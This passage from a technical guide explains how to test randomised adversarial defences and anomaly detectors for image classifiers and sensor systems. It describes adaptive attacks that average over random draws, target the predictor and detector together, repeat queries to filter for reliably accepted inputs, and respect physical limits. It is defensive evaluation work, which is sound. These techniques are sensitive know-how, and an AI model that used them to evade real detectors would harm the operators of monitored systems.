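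Their experiments covered the second and third levels. The greybox attackers knew the classifier but not the defence. On ImageNet photographs, with 100 adversarial images per attack and 200 runs, adding randomness to a filter that reduced the number of colours raised accuracy on adversarial images from 30.6% to 68.0%. Adding it to a light smoothing filter lowered accuracy slightly, from 68.1% to 66.5%. Random noise with no filter gave 67.8%, so the noise accounted for nearly all of the improvement in the first case. Accuracy on genuine images fell by 6 to 8 percentage points in both cases.

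The whitebox attacks, tested on 100 ImageNet images, defeated the new defence and two other randomised defences. Without randomness, the attack needed fewer than 20 steps to make the classifier 80% confident in the attacker's chosen answer. Against the new defence, it needed about 45 steps to reach 60% confidence with weaker noise and 140 with stronger noise. It also had to change the images more, which made it more visible.

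### Check the attack on the undefended predictor

A faulty attack makes any detector look good, so the tester should first run the attack with the defence switched off. The attack should then succeed on nearly every input. If the tester also removes the limit on how much the attack can change an input, it should succeed on all of them, because the attacker can replace the whole input. Athalye and colleagues treat a lower success rate as a sign that the attack needs more work.

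Lucas and colleagues describe another check, a brute-force search for harmful changes. They chose one to six directions in which to alter an image, laid a grid over the permitted changes in those directions, and tried every point. They also ran random searches and projected gradient descent in the same directions. The table shows the share of vulnerable images that each method found, out of all those that any method found.

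| Classifier | Grid | Gradient attack, 1 run | Gradient attack, 10 runs | Gradient attack, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Defended | 95% | 63% | 86% | 91% |

The gradient attack worked well on the undefended classifier, so the defence caused the shortfall in the second row. Harmful changes still existed, but the defence made them harder to find with a gradient. A single run would have missed more than a third of the vulnerable images.

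Six directions cover very little of an image with 3,072 values, but a grid search can be much more thorough for sensors. An attacker who can only add a constant offset to each of two sensors has two numbers to choose. Trying every combination of 100 values for each takes 10,000 tests, which covers the attacker's options closely without gradients. The detector's random draws have to stay fixed during the search, or one unlucky draw could make a harmful input look harmless.

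### Attack the predictor and the detector together

An attack on a monitored system succeeds only if it changes the prediction without raising an alarm. The tester should therefore design each altered input to do both, and measure the share of attempts that succeed. Noise-response tests and dropout detection appeared strong against attacks on the classifier alone, but failed when the attacks were also designed to evade the detector.

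The attack also has to account for every step of the defence, including steps such as rounding that give no useful gradient. For these steps, Athalye and colleagues used the real step to compute the output and a smooth approximation of it to decide how to change the input. They applied this to a 2018 set of defences by Guo and colleagues, which included dropping random pixels and rebuilding the image. Guo and colleagues had reported accuracy above 60% under attack, which they attributed to the attacker not knowing the random choices. By using the approximation and averaging over those choices, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the strongest version to zero.

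*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) gives a newer example of an attack on the whole system. The detector looks for defects in photographs of manufactured objects and shifts each image at random. The attack allows for this by averaging over ten random shifts at each step. The detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random defective object above a random sound one, so guessing would score 50%. On one dataset, the score fell from 97.7% to 76.2% under a standard attack and to 67.1% under the attack that averaged over shifts.

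On a second dataset, the standard attack did slightly more damage than the stronger one, leaving 61.8% compared with 62.5%. An attacker with more information should never do worse, so the stronger attack had probably not found the best changes. The tester should run several attacks and, as Athalye and colleagues recommend, keep the best result for each input. Suppose two attacks each evade a detector on 30 of 100 windows, with ten windows in common. Each attack alone has a 30% success rate, but an attacker who can use either one succeeds on 50% of the windows.

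*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (October 2026) partly tests for an attacker who knows the defence. It tests each defence with an averaging attack and with one that estimates and exploits the defence's pattern, and reports the more successful of the two as its main result. This is better than reporting only the averaging attack, which has little effect on the paper's own deterministic defence.

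### Average over enough draws

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on making gradients useless. They defeated six of these completely and one partly. Two of the seven depended mainly on randomness.

One defence dropped random units inside the network. It had originally been tested with a single step along a single gradient. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step and cut its accuracy to zero. The other defence resized each image at random and padded it with zeros. The paper proposing it tested an attack on a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, which left 32.8% accuracy because the attack failed on sizes and positions outside that set. The paper dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues drew new sizes and positions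 at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.0%.

Published tests typically averaged about 10 to 30 draws, according to *Stochastic Security* (2020), but that may be too few. *DRIFT* (2025) tests its own random defence with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. For the smallest changes to an image, going from 5 draws to 20 lowered accuracy under attack by 5.8 percentage points, with only 1.1 from the last ten draws. For changes eight times as large, accuracy fell by about 19 points, including 6.3 from the last ten, so even 20 draws were not enough. The tester should keep doubling the number of draws until the result barely changes, separately for each size of attack.

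#### When a simpler attack is enough

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested whether attackers needed averaging. They took five random defences that earlier researchers had broken by averaging and attacked them again with one draw per step. Otherwise, they changed only the number and size of the steps. The table compares the averaging and single-draw attacks, including the number of gradients calculated for each.

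| Defence | Gradients, averaging | Success, averaging | Gradients, one draw per step | Success, one draw per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues (cropping, pixel dropping and others) | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Xie and colleagues (resizing and padding) | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Dhillon and colleagues (dropping internal units) | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Xiao and colleagues (keeping only the strongest signals) | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
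| Roth and colleagues (noise test) | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

When an attack takes many small steps, a different random draw applies at each step, so the effects of the draws partly cancel. These defences added too little randomness to prevent this. Averaging over several draws at each step did help against stronger noise. In a test of randomised smoothing with noise at half the full range of a pixel, an attack using 100 steps with ten draws each succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for one using 1,000 steps with one draw each. Both attacks calculated 1,000 gradients.

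A tester with limited computing time should therefore try both ways of using it. If the simple attack succeeds easily, the designer also learns that the defence would fail against an attacker who doesn't know about averaging.

#### Measure the finished system on genuine inputs too

Random changes to the input cause mistakes on genuine data, so designers usually retrain the model to cope with them. Gao and colleagues found that this retraining removes much of the protection. They tested a defence that applies up to six random transformations to each photograph. Retraining raised accuracy on genuine photographs above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. A test run before the final retraining can therefore greatly overstate the protection.

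Their mathematical example also shows how a common way of scoring can mislead. A single reading averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier goes by its sign. The defence adds a random amount that averages 1. If that amount also has a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can move the reading by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

| Version | Correct, no attack | Correct, under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
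|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random amount added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random amount added, classifier retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Majority vote over many draws, classifier retrained | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Many papers report only the last column, because they discard inputs that the model got wrong before the attack. By that measure, the defence in the second row is the most robust, yet it gives the fewest correct answers under attack. It makes the model misclassify some inputs even without an attack, mainly those that were already close to the decision boundary, and the measure excludes them. A tester should also publish the first two columns or, for a detector, the false alarm rate alongside the miss rate.

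### Raise the effort until the result stops moving

The tester should increase the number of steps, restarts and draws, and plot the attack's success rate against each, because a result from a single setting is weak evidence of what a more patient attacker could do. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how long each attack took to converge. They consider it meaningless to limit an attacker's computing power artificially, for example to a few thousand steps, since a defence that takes ten seconds to beat is no more robust than one that takes one second.

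*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) illustrates how to read such a plot. A randomised image classifier that was 86.8% accurate on genuine images kept 76.1% accuracy after 100 attack steps, with five restarts and five draws per step. Accuracy had fallen with every increase in steps. The paper reasonably takes this as evidence that the attack had not become stuck, but more steps might have lowered accuracy further, so 76.1% is probably too high. The paper also warns that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce the figure. Five draws per step proved far too few in *DRIFT*, although on a different defence.

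An attacker who can only send queries may have fewer steps for the search if each step averages over more queries. *Random Logit Scaling* avoids this by keeping 1,000 steps and letting the total number of queries grow, to 5,000 with five queries per step and 10,000 with ten. If a real attacker could send only 1,000 queries in total, the tester should report that case separately.

#### Compare with a version that uses fixed draws

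A result that has levelled off may still be wrong if the same randomness hinders every attack. Lucas and colleagues suggest testing the defence with fixed random draws that the attacker knows. If it resists attacks almost as well, most of the protection comes from something other than randomness.

They did this for three defences. For randomised smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust once the vote included around five noisy copies. The second defence adds noise and then nudges the image towards more typical ones, and its two versions performed almost identically. The third, DiffPure, adds noise and uses a diffusion model to remove it. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with new noise each time, 67% with one fixed pattern and 83% when it alternated between two.

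I would read the jump from 67% to 83% cautiously, because it could mean either that few changes work under both patterns or that the attack was poorly suited to the alternation. The tester could check by making the attack average over both patterns at every step. If accuracy then fell back towards 67%, the extra robustness would have come from a weak attack. Tramèr and colleagues found in their re-tests that small differences in an attack's implementation can determine whether it works, and that randomness added without a clear principle "rarely" helps a defence.

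### Let the attacker try again

On a single attempt, a detector that makes new draws and one with a fixed, randomly chosen draw have the same average miss rate, provided that the attacker has not studied the fixed one. They differ only when the attacker repeats an input, which is how Lucas and colleagues' persistent attacker overcame randomised smoothing. A test with one attempt per input cannot reveal this difference. Sharad and colleagues' formal definition of success, for instance, allows only one altered version of each image, which stops trivial variations from counting as extra successes but also excludes repeated attempts.

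An attacker can also learn which answers are random by repeating queries. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* simulates this with five datasets, including mouse movements that distinguish people from bots. The defender trained 50 simple classifiers, each on half of the features, and let them vote. It accepted each input with a probability equal to the share of classifiers that voted for it. The attacker sent trial inputs and used the accepted ones to build more.

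At first the attacker trusted every answer. The random answers misled it, and the share of attacks that the system accepted fell by an average of 22.9%. The attacker then sent each trial input five times and kept only those that the system accepted every time. The share of successful attacks went back up by 16.7%, to within 5.1% of the rate against the same kind of voting system without randomness.

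Sending the same input five times works well for the attacker because it filters out inputs that the system accepts only some of the time. An input that the system accepts half the time passes all five queries only 3% of the time (0.5⁵). At an acceptance rate of 80%, it passes all five 33% of the time, and at 99%, it does so 95% of the time. The attacker ends up with inputs that the system nearly always accepts, without having to predict any of the random draws. This takes five times as many queries, and each rejected query may raise an alarm.

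If a real attacker could see the answers to their queries, the test should therefore include an attacker who repeats queries. The detector might notice exact repeats, since two windows of noisy sensor readings are almost never identical. An attacker could avoid this by varying the readings slightly, so the test should include slightly varied repeats too.

### Score finished attacks on fresh draws

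An attack that stops as soon as it gets past the detector may have succeeded only because of a lucky random draw. Suppose an altered input passes 10% of draws, and the attacker tries it under a new draw at each of 100 steps. It is almost certain to pass at least once, so the tester would record a success, even though the same input has only a 10% chance of passing on the next draw.

Scoring on the draws used to build the attack can also make a defence look too strong or too weak, depending on how the attack ended. The tester should save the altered inputs and run them again under new draws. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) does this for defences that remove noise with generative models. When it re-scored inputs from an earlier attack, accuracy was substantially higher than the original test had reported. It also found that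 results based on a single draw varied a lot. For one defence, re-scoring took 27 seconds per image, while repeating the standard evaluation took 13 minutes.

As in calibration, the detector should use as many draws per decision in this test as it will in service. *Stochastic Security* recommends judging a random classifier by its average output over many draws, which suits a system that averages many draws in service. If a detector makes only one draw per reading, that average would hide the variation that a persistent attacker exploits.

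#### One experiment, several success rates

Suppose a tester builds 100 attacks and runs each one under 20 fresh draws. The detector misses 200 of the 2,000 altered inputs, or 10%, but 60 of the 100 attacks get past it at least once. The results might look like this:

| Number of attacks | Draws passed by each, out of 20 | Total passes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 |
| 15 | 6 | 90 |
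| 5 | 14 | 70 |

An attacker who has one physical attempt and picks one of these attacks without knowing how good it is has a 10% chance of success. An attacker with a copy of the system can rehearse offline and choose one of the five best attacks, which pass about 70% of the time. The tester should run those five again with new random draws, since some may have ranked highest by luck.

For an attacker with unlimited retries, the more relevant figure is the 60% of attacks that passed at least once in 20 draws. Even that is a minimum, because any attack with some chance of passing will get through eventually, and the 40 attacks that never passed may still have such a chance. An attack that passes 14% of draws has about a 5% chance of failing all 20. To be 95% confident that an attack's pass rate is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 draws without a pass.

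Most real attackers fall in between. If the operator locks out a source after three alarms, the attacker has three attempts. If the rates in the table are accurate, an attack chosen at random would succeed within three attempts about 20% of the time. The tester should base the number of attempts on the planned response to alarms, and publish the results for each attack so that others can calculate success rates for different cases.

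Some researchers use a stricter measure. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested random defences, they also counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. This convincingly shows that a defence has failed, because nobody can attribute the result to luck. But it would be dangerous as a measure of safety. None of the attacks in the table passes all 20 draws, so a designer who used this rule would report an attack success rate of zero.

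The 2,000 results also contain less information than 2,000 independent results would, because 20 draws of the same attack tend to give similar results. With independent results, the margin of error on the 10% would be about 1.3 percentage points, but the differences between attacks in the table make it about 3.3 points. Testing more attacks would reduce the margin much faster than testing more draws per attack.

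### Respect the physical limits

An attack that works on a stored table of readings may be impossible on a working machine, so the tester should restrict the attacker to sensors they could reach, values those sensors can produce, and changes no faster than the equipment can make. If a power grid's control room checks readings against a physical model of the grid, false data must also fit that model.

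Timing can restrict an attacker in ways that most tests leave out. An engine predictor may use a window of 50 cycles, but someone altering readings in transit has to send the first before seeing the fiftieth. An attack that adjusts the whole window at once therefore relies on readings the attacker would not yet have. When successive windows overlap, each altered reading also appears in up to 50 of them, and the attacker has to avoid detection in every one. The tester can reproduce both conditions by feeding the altered readings through the complete system one at a time.

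A spoofer may also lack precise control over what the sensor measures. If a false signal meant to add ten degrees sometimes adds eight and sometimes twelve, the attack has to work across that range. The averaging attack was originally designed for this kind of uncertainty, so the tester can use it to average over both the attacker's errors and the detector's random draws.

Sharad and colleagues suggest that random defences may be safe enough where the attacker has little time or can make only small changes. Their whitebox results partly support this, since attacks needed more steps and larger changes when the randomness was stronger. But 140 steps at 5 milliseconds each take 0.7 seconds. That delay could protect a brake controller from an attacker who has to calculate each false reading live, but not an engine monitor that runs once per flight. It also doesn't help if the attacker can predict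 the genuine readings and prepare in advance.

This does not conflict with Athalye and colleagues' objection to limits on computing power. A radio wave's travel time limits every attacker, but a real attacker can ignore a test's cap on offline calculations. The tester should run the attack with and without the physical limits. If the attack succeeds only without them, the system's safety depends on those limits, and the designer has to make sure they would hold against someone with better equipment.

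### Signs of a weak test

Published evaluations often contain enough detail to reveal a weak test. These are the main warning signs:

- The detector used a fixed seed or the same secret throughout, so the test did not measure whether an attacker could predict the next draw.
- The testers built every attack on the undefended model. The detection rate then applies only to attackers who don't know about the detector.
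- The attack used one draw per step with no check on whether more draws, or more and smaller steps, would help.
- There were only a few dozen inputs, or heavily overlapping ones. Even if a detector catches all of 30 independent attacks, its miss rate could be as high as 10%.
- The report gives a detection rate but no false alarm rate. A detector that flags everything catches every attack.
- A weaker attack beat a stronger one. In one 2018 defence, examples built on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while the designers' direct attack left 80%. Athalye and colleagues' improved attack cut it to 30%.
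- Random guessing found harmful inputs that the gradient attack had missed, or larger permitted changes did not make the attack more successful.
- The success rate was still rising at the highest level of effort.
- The testers allowed one attempt per input, although a real attacker could try again.
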